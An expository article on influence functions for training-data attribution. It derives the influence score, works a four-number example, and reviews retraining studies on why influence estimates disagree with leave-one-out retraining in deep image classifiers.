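# Why influence function estimates can disagree with retraining in deep neural networks

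## Influence functions and the leave-one-out effect they approximate

Influence functions, a method from robust statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were given more or less weight, or removed. Statisticians developed the theory in the 1970s, partly to find single observations that could greatly change an estimate. Influence functions were little used in machine learning until Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to trace individual predictions back to the training examples most responsible. Researchers have since used them to find mislabelled data and to detect data poisoning, the planting of harmful training examples. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) mentions their use on language models with 50 billion parameters.

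The obvious way to learn what a training example contributed to a model is to delete it, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a training set of a million takes a million training runs. Influence functions are meant to estimate this effect from the finished model, without retraining. For simple models, the estimates agree well with actual retraining. In deep neural networks they often do not, and researchers disagree about why. The estimates may be wrong, they may accurately measure a different quantity, or retraining may be too noisy to judge them by.

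Some notation makes the comparison exact. Training a model means choosing its parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make a loss small. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on a single example z, a measure of how badly the model does on it. With N training examples, training minimises the average

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

and θ̂ denotes the parameters that achieve the minimum. (If the training objective includes a penalty on large weights, L absorbs it.) The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of z is the change that results from retraining without z. One can measure it in the parameters, as θ̂₋z − θ̂, where θ̂₋z minimises the loss on the other N − 1 examples, or in the loss on a test example, as L(z_test, θ̂₋z) − L(z_test, θ̂). A positive change in test loss means that the model does worse without z, so z was helping.

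### From removal to a formula

An example is either in the training set or out of it, and calculus needs something that varies smoothly. The way round this is to give z an adjustable weight. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set the argument out in terms of a response function, the map from that weight to the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss:

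r(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 every example has its full weight, so r(0) = θ̂. At ε = 1/N the term for z cancels, so r(1/N) = θ̂₋z. The LOO effect on the parameters is therefore r(1/N) − r(0). This assumes that the loss has a unique minimum for each value of ε, because otherwise r is not a function. Strong convexity guarantees a unique minimum, since a strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount.

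At a minimum the gradient, the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters, is zero. This is the stationarity condition:

∇J(r(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0.

Setting ε = 0 gives ∇J(θ̂) = 0, which holds only for a **converged model**, one whose training reached the minimum. If training stopped early, the first equation of the derivation is false.

The condition holds for every ε near zero, so the derivative of its left-hand side with respect to ε must be zero as well. Differentiating gives

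[∇²J(r(ε)) − ε ∇²L(z, r(ε))] r′(ε) − ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the brackets drops out, leaving H r′(0) = ∇L(z, θ̂). Here H = ∇²J(θ̂) is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the derivative gives

r′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This step requires a **positive definite Hessian** (all eigenvalues above zero), so that the Hessian is invertible and θ̂ is a strict local minimum. The implicit function theorem, which justifies treating r as differentiable, also requires the Hessian to be invertible.

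The derivative r′(0) is, up to sign, the influence function. It gives the rate at which the parameters start to move as z loses weight. To reach the LOO effect one follows that initial direction in a straight line as far as ε = 1/N:

θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The straight line is a good guide only for a **small perturbation**, meaning that r must bend little between 0 and 1/N. Finally, the chain rule turns a shift in parameters into a change in test loss:

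influence score = (1/N) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The influence score is the estimated change in loss on the test example if z were removed, so a positive score means that removal would raise the loss. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*, Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to added weight, which flips the sign. Many papers also leave out the factor 1/N, which doesn't change the ranking of the examples.

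The formula compares two gradients, but H⁻¹ gives a training example more weight if it pushes the parameters in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, because the other examples offer little resistance there. Koh and Liang left H⁻¹ out for a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the model recognise a given test 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. With the full formula, they found 7s that were in fact harmful.

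Neural networks usually break these assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that a network's loss surface often has flat or downward-curving directions at the end of training, and that developers rarely train to convergence.

### A worked example

The estimate is not exact even when every assumption about the shape of the loss holds. For example, consider a model with a single parameter θ, which it predicts for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With squared loss, L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)², the best prediction is the mean, θ̂ = 4. The second derivative of this loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1, and the gradient for an example z is θ̂ − z. For the number 10, the gradient is −6, and dividing by N = 4 gives a predicted shift of −1.5. Removing 10 actually changes the mean to 2, a shift of −2. For the number 1, the gradient is +3 and the predicted shift is +0.75, but removing it changes the mean to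 5, a shift of +1.

The table also includes the other two removals and the effect on a test example with the value 5, for which the full model's loss is 0.5.

| Removed | Predicted shift in mean | Actual shift | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | +1.50 | +4.00 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

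Every predicted shift in the mean is too small by the same factor, 4/3 here and N/(N − 1) in general, so the estimates still rank the four examples correctly. The error comes from the Hessian H, which is the curvature of the loss on all four numbers. Removing 10 leaves three of the four terms in the loss, which reduces the curvature from 1 to 3/4. Dividing by 3/4 instead of 1 gives the exact answer.

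That repair is a Newton step on the loss without z, using that loss's own Hessian. Newton's method approximates a loss by a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's minimum. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that an influence function differs from this Newton step only in ignoring how removing z changes the Hessian. When the loss is quadratic, as it is here, a single Newton step gives exactly the retrained model.

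The test-loss columns contain a further error because the chain rule treats the test loss as linear when it is quadratic. The estimate for 10 is now too small by a factor of 2.7, and the estimate for 1 is too large. The estimates are still in the correct order, but this is not guaranteed in general.

With more than one parameter, the missing factor differs from example to example. In linear regression it is 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fitted value at that point depends on the point itself. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives this correction for ordinary least squares and an analogous one for logistic regression. For a simple mean, h is 1/N, so the factor is N/(N − 1). In ordinary least squares, the leverages sum to the number of parameters p, so their average is p/N.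 The correction is therefore negligible with a hundred parameters and fifty thousand examples, but large when there are nearly as many parameters as examples. Because it also varies between examples, leaving it out can change their ranking as well as shrink the estimates.

### Computing the estimate in a large model

For the mean, inverting H meant dividing by one. In general, H has a row and a column for every parameter. A computer can handle the Hessian of a classifier with 7,840 parameters, which has about 61 million entries, but a network with a hundred million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store in practice. Forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of Np² + p³ operations for N training examples and p parameters.

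The formula requires only the inverse-Hessian-vector product H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), a single vector, rather than H⁻¹ itself. Because H is symmetric, one can compute this vector once for each test example and then score every training example by a dot product with its gradient. Multiplying a vector by H for one example takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require forming the matrix. Both of the solvers that Koh and Liang adopted use this fact. Conjugate gradient finds H⁻¹v by searching for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, and in practice users stop it long before the p steps that an exact answer could take. LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) adds up the first terms of the series v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …, where I is the identity matrix, and estimates H afresh at each step from a small random sample of the training data.

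Iterative solvers like these eventually approach the right answer, but Hong and colleagues observe that they often need thousands of steps. The alternative is to replace H with a simpler matrix whose structure makes it easy to invert. Where H has zero or negative eigenvalues, practitioners also either add a positive constant to its diagonal (damping) or substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the network's own curvature. An influence score for a neural network therefore approximates a quantity that itself approximates the LOO effect.

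### Two ways to retrain, two ways to correlate

Checking an influence estimate requires removing an example z and training again. Cold-start retraining repeats the whole process without z from the initial weights, while warm-start retraining continues without z from the trained weights θ̂. Both end at the same minimum if the loss without z has only one, but they can end at different minima if it has many.

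Cold-start and warm-start retraining can disagree with as few as two training examples. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. The loss on example A depends only on the first weight and is zero only when that weight equals 1. The loss on example B likewise depends only on the second weight. Training on both gives (1, 1). Now remove B. A cold start, which retrains from the initial weights, gives (1, 0) because nothing moves the second weight. A warm start, which continues from the trained weights, stays at (1, 1) because the loss on A is already zero. The measured effect of B is therefore the second weight's entire value under a cold start and zero under a warm start. The influence function also gives zero, because the gradient of the loss on B vanishes once the model fits B perfectly.

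Bae and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a quadratic loss with many minima settles on the one nearest its starting point, and that influence functions relate more naturally to the warm start because they describe small movements around θ̂. Experimenters have used both warm and cold starts. In their cold-start runs, Bae and colleagues kept the original initial weights and, for the length of the original training, the original batch order, to limit random differences between runs. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used a warm start in their smallest experiment, training a network for 7,500 more steps after its original 60,000.

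Researchers usually measure agreement between the estimated and actual effects of a set of examples with either Pearson or Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures how closely their rank orders match. Both range from −1 to 1, and a uniform underestimate lowers neither, so both are exactly 1 for the shifts in the mean in the table above.

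The Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ sharply when one example dominates. For the test-loss columns of the table, Pearson is 0.99 and Spearman is 1. Swapping the predictions for the numbers 1 and 3 reverses the predicted order of the three small effects, yet Pearson falls only to 0.97, while Spearman drops to 0.2. Pearson stays high because of the single large effect of the number 10, which Spearman weights no more than any other rank. Basu and colleagues argue that Spearman is often the better choice, since most people who use influence scores want the important examples in the right order. But when most true effects are close to zero, their order is largely noise, and Spearman gives that noise full weight.

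### Results for convex models

Logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, satisfies the derivation's assumptions about shape when trained with a penalty on the squared size of the weights (L2 regularisation). Koh and Liang trained such a model, with 7,840 parameters and a penalty of 0.01, on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one test image that the model misclassified, they found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. LiSSA did nearly as well as conjugate gradient, and even a single, noisier run found the most influential images. Bae and colleagues likewise found only small discrepancies for regularised logistic regression on two medical datasets. Koh and Liang also report a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between predicted and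 actual changes for a small convolutional network.

Removing one image from 55,000 is a very small perturbation. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets and chose many of them to be coherent, such as clusters of similar examples, so that removal would change the model substantially. The errors in size were often large, and the estimates were mostly too small, yet the Spearman correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The four numbers show the same pattern on a much smaller scale. This pattern was observed in experiments and is not guaranteed, and the same paper constructs counterexamples in which the relationship between estimate and effect does not hold.

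The ratio of parameters to examples affects the accuracy of influence estimates as much as the size of the group does. Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates with retraining for logistic regression on image, text and audio data. The estimates for a set of film reviews were accurate when examples far outnumbered parameters, but they underestimated the effect of retraining by more as the researchers cut the number of examples. Multiplying each example's estimate by its own 1/(1 − h) removed most of the underestimate in essentially every case, so the neglected change in the Hessian accounts for most of the error in these models.

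Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derive error rates for logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs, with p much smaller than √N. When one typical example is removed, the error of the influence estimate scales as p^(3/2)/N² and that of a Newton step as p/N², ignoring logarithmic factors. The influence estimate's error is therefore larger by a factor of about √p, even in a setting that suits influence functions.

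Regularisation narrows the gap between influence estimates and the true leave-one-out effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested plain influence estimates on a dataset of 1,800 dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features each, and found them accurate only under a strong L2 penalty. The penalty adds curvature that does not change when an example is removed, so the Hessian changes proportionally less and the linear extrapolation has a smaller error.

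## Retraining tests that found influence estimates unreliable

An early comparison on a neural network favoured influence functions. Koh and Liang tested a convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. It had only 2,616 parameters, and they used a tenth of MNIST because the test required so much retraining. For one misclassified test image, they found the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, then removed each in turn and retrained for 30,000 steps from a warm start. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, even though the derivation's assumptions had failed. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01.

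This result came from one test image and one very small network. Nguyen, Seo and Oh observe in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) that such validations usually cover few test examples, because measuring leave-one-out effects takes so much computation. Basu and colleagues (ICLR 2021) tested how far the result extends, and their findings were mostly pessimistic.

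### The argument and the replies to it

The case against influence functions in deep networks has three premises:

1. An influence score is an estimate of the LOO effect.
2. Retraining a network without an example measures its LOO effect.
3. In deep networks, influence scores correlate poorly with the results of retraining.

The conclusion is that influence scores in deep networks are unreliable.

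Two groups argue that the scores estimate something other than the LOO effect in a deep network. Bae and colleagues argue that the scores accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the parameters that result from downweighting an example while penalising changes in the network's training-set predictions and in its weights. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, argue that the scores predict only the result of a short period of further training on the reweighted loss. In their analysis, a small change to the loss makes two training runs drift apart until a linear extrapolation from one to the other fails.

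Other researchers argue that retraining, as usually practised, is not a sound measurement. K and Søgaard (*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, 2021) found that retraining results barely agree across random initialisations. Nguyen and colleagues argue that randomness in training often outweighs the effect of a single example. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, 2023) object to the warm start and to Spearman correlation, which can be high even when the estimated and actual effects differ greatly in size.

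None of these replies denies that the measured correlations are often low. Epifano and colleagues dispute that network size explains the results on one small dataset, but their own tests on larger image datasets agree with the pessimistic ones. Over ten repetitions, they found a significant Spearman correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. (They computed influence from the last layer's parameters alone, which may have lowered the correlations.)

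How to interpret the low correlations depends on which objection is right. If the scores estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect, they can estimate it accurately and still mislead a user who wants to know what deleting an example would do. If retraining is too noisy, even a perfect estimate would correlate poorly with it, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the scores' accuracy.

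The main tests date from 2020 and 2021. Researchers have since re-examined both the leave-one-out target and the noise in retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type language models with and without selected data and found that the highest-scored examples were relevant on average.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) had earlier used the word "fragile" in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They changed which training images ranked as influential by altering a test image in ways a viewer could not see, without changing the network's label. For influence functions, they used a classifier of roses and sunflowers and trained only its last layer, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. Influence scores can be accurate for such a model. They did no retraining, so their result doesn't show whether the true LOO effects change just as abruptly between the original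 and altered images.

### Tests on deeper image classifiers

Basu and colleagues largely kept Koh and Liang's procedure but changed the network. They trained six convolutional networks on MNIST and five of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They left the smallest network, which resembled Koh and Liang's, out of the CIFAR-10 tests because it classified the photographs poorly. LeNet, a 1990s design, had 44,000 parameters. The VGG and ResNet networks are much deeper, and the numbers in their names count their layers.

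For each network, the researchers chose two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 training images with the highest influence scores one at a time, retraining after each removal from a warm start for 6% of the original number of steps. They then correlated the 40 changes in test loss with the 40 predictions. Warm starts reduced the computation for each set of 40 retrainings from the equivalent of 40 full training runs to 2.4.

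The table gives the results for networks trained with weight decay (L2 regularisation). Each cell shows the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
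| VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.49 / 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 |

On MNIST, influence estimates agreed well with retraining for the small convolutional network (CNN), as Koh and Liang had found, but poorly for ResNet-50 on both test images. For LeNet, they agreed well on one image and poorly on the other. Basu and colleagues describe a consistent decline with depth, which they also studied in separate sweeps over tiny networks. The table is better evidence for a gap between the smallest network and the deep ones than for a steady decline. ResNet-18, for example, has a higher Pearson correlation on MNIST than either VGG network.

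The correlations are also imprecise because each is based on only forty points. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is −0.08 to 0.51 for ResNet-50's correlation of 0.24 and 0.21 to 0.70 for ResNet-18's 0.49. These intervals overlap so much that the data don't establish a difference between the two networks. The small CNN's correlation of 0.95 has an interval of 0.91 to 0.97, well above both.

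The correlations were higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. For the highest-loss image, four of the five networks had Pearson correlations above 0.6. Basu and colleagues call the drop for the median image marginal across most networks, but the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.25 for ResNet-18 and from 0.81 to 0.45 for LeNet. They suggest that the influence scores did better on CIFAR-10 because networks of a given depth have less spare capacity there (are less over-parameterised) than on MNIST.

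The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation poorly. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, so the same network should have less capacity to spare. Yet when Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it and used several test images, the correlations were only 0.15 (Pearson) and 0.11 (Spearman). The comparison is imperfect because they halved the weight decay for CIFAR-100. They found similarly low correlations in a run on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, with a network that was still improving.

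Basu and colleagues say the precise reasons for the variation are hard to establish. They suggest that the shape of the loss surface differs between networks, and that the weight-decay factor of 0.001 used throughout the table may not have suited every network.

### The choice of test and training images

Results also varied widely within a single network. In a separate experiment, Basu and colleagues trained the small CNN on a tenth of MNIST and selected several test images with high losses. For each test image, they left out the 100 training images with the highest scores one at a time, retraining the network each time. The Spearman correlation was 0.92 for the best test image and 0.38 for the worst.

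Koh and Liang's single test image, and the two per network in the table, are therefore small samples from a wide range. A middling entry could reflect the network or just the image. But a further check suggests that the main contrast is real. When Basu and colleagues used eight test images spread over four levels of loss for the tenth of MNIST, the Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.91 and 0.78, far above those for CIFAR-100.

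When Basu and colleagues repeated the small-CNN experiment with 100 training images whose influence scores were around the 30th percentile, the correlations fell sharply. They conclude that influence estimates are precise only for the highest-scored images.

But the correlation would fall even if the estimates were equally precise for both groups, because the true effects of the middling images probably differ less from one another. Suppose that each score equals the true effect plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true effects in a group have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between scores and effects is

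3 / √(3² + 1²) = 0.95.

If the true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.3, it is

0.3 / √(0.3² + 1²) = 0.29.

The errors are the same size in both cases. Basu and colleagues note that the middling images' scores vary less. The drop still shows that the scores cannot rank middling images correctly. This matters a great deal when ranking a whole training set, but little when looking for the few most influential examples.

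The 40-image tests can't show how many influential images the scores missed, because they covered only the highest-scored images. They can only identify images whose scores were high despite having little effect.

### Cold and warm starts

Such a short warm start is a shortcut, so Basu and colleagues compared it with cold starts. They concluded that it was an adequate substitute, because the two methods produced similar weights and the influence scores correlated about equally well with the results of each.

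Influence scores can correlate equally well with two benchmarks that disagree with each other. If the scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with both benchmarks, the correlation between the benchmarks can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If the scores correlate at 0.95 with both, the benchmarks must correlate at 0.8 or more. The check is therefore more convincing when the scores correlate strongly with the benchmarks, but the choice of benchmark matters most when they correlate weakly. The small difference in weights between the two starts is more direct evidence, but it would have to be small compared with the change from removing one image, which is also very small.

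Bae and colleagues later found that influence scores correlated quite differently with cold-start and warm-start retraining. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation for AlexNet, another convolutional network, was −0.16 with cold-start retraining and 0.51 with warm-start retraining. For VGG13, it was 0.45 with the cold start and −0.28 with the warm start. The two correlations differed by at least 0.5 in four of their five networks.

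Their design made agreement harder to find. They removed 20 training examples chosen at random, whereas Basu and colleagues had removed the 40 with the highest scores, so most of the true effects were probably close to zero. With only 20 points, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance. The figures are too imprecise to show which start suits a particular network, but they don't support treating cold and warm starts as interchangeable.

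Epifano and colleagues tracked the loss on a test example during retraining from a warm start. The loss settled smoothly for a small network trained on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, but jumped sharply for a network trained on MNIST. They interpret the jump as a sign that the network had left the minimum where it started. If they are right, a warm start does not always produce the small local movement that an influence function describes.

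### Agreement between training runs

The tests described so far compare influence scores with retraining. K and Søgaard instead compared training runs with one another. They trained one small convolutional network, with weight decay, on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, and another on about 800 images of the handwritten letters A and B from the CoMNIST dataset. At this size they could invert the damped Hessian exactly, so an approximate solver could not have caused any instability in the scores. They measured each LOO effect with a cold start.

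They then changed one aspect of training at a time: the random initial weights, the order of the training data, or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). For each of 200 test images, they correlated the training examples' scores in one run with their scores in another. The table shows the average Pearson correlations on MNIST. It includes two simpler measures. One is the dot product of the training and test gradients, and the other is TracIn, which sums such dot products over checkpoints saved during training.

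| Measure | Different initial weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO effect, by retraining | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Influence score | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| TracIn | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

On the letters, neither the LOO effect nor the influence score had any correlation above 0.02. The most influential examples were slightly more consistent. Across different initial weights on MNIST, the top tenth of training examples overlapped by 26% for influence scores and 19% for LOO effects, compared with about 10% by chance.

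A gradient dot product is the influence formula without the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. Since the dot products were fairly stable, most of the instability in the influence scores must come from H⁻¹. K and Søgaard also found that small changes in damping altered the scores considerably. Stable scores are not necessarily accurate, however, because a method could give each example the same arbitrary score in every run.

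Schioppa and colleagues cite K and Søgaard's paper, along with Basu and colleagues', as showing that influence scores correlate poorly with retraining. But K and Søgaard's stability tests compare each measure with itself across runs, so they mainly address whether retraining is a sound benchmark. If two retraining measurements of the same effects correlate at 0.04, even a perfect estimate of what the runs have in common would correlate at only about √0.04 = 0.2 with either measurement.

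Basu and colleagues had found more consistent results when they compared LeNet models trained on MNIST with different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates). The Pearson correlation between influence scores and retraining was 0.72, with a spread of 0.04. Both findings can be true because an influence score and a warm start both depend on one particular set of trained weights, so the two can agree within each run. Another run ends at other weights, where different examples may matter. Influence scores could therefore be informative about the network that produced them but useless for predicting the result of a fresh training run.

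K and Søgaard also argue that the LOO effect would be a poor standard even without random variation. They describe a classifier whose decision boundary depends on two nearby examples of the same class. Removing either example hardly moves the boundary, because the other holds it in place, but removing both changes it completely. Each example therefore has an LOO effect close to zero, even though the pair matters. Their objection is to measuring one example at a time. Retraining still measures each example's individual effect correctly here, and an influence score near zero would also be correct.

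They propose averaging the scores over many networks. To test this, they computed average scores from 20 networks with different initial weights and data orders, did the same with 20 others, and correlated the two sets of averages. On MNIST, averaging raised the Pearson correlation for LOO effects from 0.24 to 0.60, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.05 to 0.13. For TracIn, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.94. Averaging did not improve the correlations for influence scores, which stayed within 0.01 of zero. This may be because a nearly singular Hessian sometimes produces enormous scores, which would dominate an average of 20.

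K and Søgaard then looked for a test that did not require a leave-one-out benchmark. They were wary of judging influence scores by whether the top-ranked training examples look like the test example. Basu and colleagues had found, for instance, that two of the five most influential training images for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird did not show birds. K and Søgaard point out that examples of one class can help a network recognise another by contrast, so such a result is not necessarily a mistake.

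They used data poisoning instead, because it provides a known answer. They added a trigger pattern to 100 MNIST training images of 0s and relabelled them as 1s. A network trained on this data learns to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1, so the poisoned training images should be the most influential ones for that prediction. They did the same with the letters, and averaged the scores over 20 networks and 100 poisoned test images.

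On MNIST, the averaged influence scores were higher for the poisoned images than for the clean ones, as they should have been. On the letters, influence functions failed to identify the poisoned images, while TracIn and the cosine similarity between gradients succeeded. The scores from individual networks again varied widely. The failure on the letters cannot be due to noisy retraining, because the test involves no retraining without particular examples. But the test concerns a group of examples, and LOO effects might fail it too, because with one poisoned image removed, the others would still train the network to respond to the trigger.

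## Network depth and width

The networks that did badly on MNIST differ from the small CNN in design as well as size, so comparing them can't show whether size itself lowers the correlations. A cleaner test changes only the depth (the number of layers) or only the width (the number of units in each hidden layer). Several groups have run such tests, and their results conflict.

### Sweeps on the Iris data

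Basu and colleagues trained small networks to sort the 150 Iris flowers into three species. The networks had few enough weights for the researchers to compute and invert the exact Hessian, so an approximate solver could not have caused the errors in the influence estimates. For each network, they took the test flower with the highest loss and compared influence scores with warm-start retraining for the top sixth of the training examples (at most 25 flowers).

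The Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results fell as the network got deeper, with a considerable drop by a depth of eight layers. This happened with both tanh and ReLU activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit). At a fixed depth, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Using LiSSA instead of the exact Hessian made the correlations only slightly worse, though the difference grew with depth.

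They also compared how far the weights moved with how far the influence function predicted they would. The rank correlation between the two distances also fell with depth, and the mismatch was particularly large beyond five layers. In deep networks, the predicted weight change is therefore already wrong before the chain rule converts it into a predicted change in test loss.

With so few flowers, the correlations are imprecise. If each comes from 25 points, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.92 for the narrow network and 0.21 to 0.78 for the wide one.

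### Whether high curvature explains the decline

Basu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to curvature. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the largest curvature in any direction, rose steadily with depth. They argue that high curvature increases the Taylor error, the error from treating the response function as a straight line. In support, they report that when they raised the weight decay of a deeper network from 0.03 to 0.075, the curvature fell substantially and the Spearman correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.72.

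However, a large eigenvalue cannot cause a Taylor error by itself. Multiplying the whole loss by ten makes every eigenvalue and every gradient ten times larger, so the predicted shift H⁻¹∇L and the location of every minimum stay the same.

Differentiating the stationarity condition a second time shows what does matter. For a model with one parameter, let J″ and J‴ be the second and third derivatives of the training loss, and L″ the second derivative of the loss on the removed example, all at θ̂. Then

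r″(0) = [2 L″ r′(0) − J‴ r′(0)²] / J″,

and the leading error of the straight-line estimate is r″(0)/(2N²). The first term is large when the removed example supplies much of the curvature, as the number 10 did in the worked example. The second is large when the curvature changes quickly as the parameter moves. J″ itself is in the denominator, so for the same values of r′, L″ and J‴, more curvature means a smaller error.

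Deep networks may well have both a high top eigenvalue and rapidly changing curvature. In that case, the eigenvalue would correlate with the error but not cause it. The weight-decay experiment doesn't settle whether the eigenvalue is the cause, because a stronger penalty also adds curvature in the flat directions, where the estimate is most prone to error.

### A repeat of the Iris sweeps

Epifano and colleagues repeated the depth and width sweeps 50 times and tested the results statistically. They tried training with and without weight decay, with averaged weights, and with a Bayesian network that learns a distribution over each weight. Neither depth nor width had a significant effect on the Spearman correlation in any of these settings. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to that study's lack of statistical testing. They also write that the top eigenvalue still rose with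 depth and width. That would count against the eigenvalue as an explanation, but the caption to their plot reports no significant difference.

Their experiment did not exactly repeat the original, because they retrained only the last layer of each network and computed influence from that layer's gradients, with damping of 0.01. Retraining is a convex problem when the earlier layers are frozen. In the depth sweep, every hidden layer had five units, so the last layer had 18 parameters (15 weights and 3 biases) at every depth. This test would miss most of the ways depth could harm influence estimates for a whole network, so the null result is stronger evidence about last-layer influence than about the claim it was meant to check.

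### Linearisation error in wider and deeper networks

Bae and colleagues ran much larger sweeps on a tenth of MNIST, using fully connected networks. They varied the width from 16 to 8,192 units with two hidden layers, and the depth from 1 to 15 layers with 1,024 units in each. They split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. One part, the linearisation error, consists only of the Taylor error, and it shrank as the networks grew wider. They found no strong relation between depth and any of the five parts, and noted that this differs from the Iris results.

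The two groups measured different things, so both results can be true. Bae and colleagues measured the distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. A correlation also depends on how much the true effects vary. If a deeper network halved the true effects and left the errors in the estimates unchanged, the correlation would fall, but the distance between the estimates and the true effects would not change.

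Bae and colleagues also isolated the Taylor error, which the Iris experiment did not do. In the Iris experiment, the gap between predicted and retrained weights included the effects of anything else that happened during the 7,500 extra steps, such as further progress by a network that had not quite converged. In Bae and colleagues' standard two-layer MNIST network, the Taylor error was zero to three decimal places, while the difference between cold and warm starts was about 0.2. Their calculation included a damping penalty that holds the weights close to their trained values, which helps keep the Taylor error small. Even so, the Taylor error seems unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement in networks like these.

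### Very wide networks

There is a theoretical reason for the linearisation error to shrink with width. Take a network with m hidden units whose output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by √m. To change the output by a given amount, training can move every unit a little. The required movement per unit shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so in a very wide network each unit stays close to where it started. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights then hardly changes during training, and

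f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where f is the network's output and θ₀ its initial weights. The output is still a nonlinear function of the input x, but it is almost linear in the weights. With squared loss, the training loss is therefore almost quadratic. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression, which predicts from the training labels according to how similar each training input is to the test input. The measure of similarity is the dot product of the two inputs' gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel.

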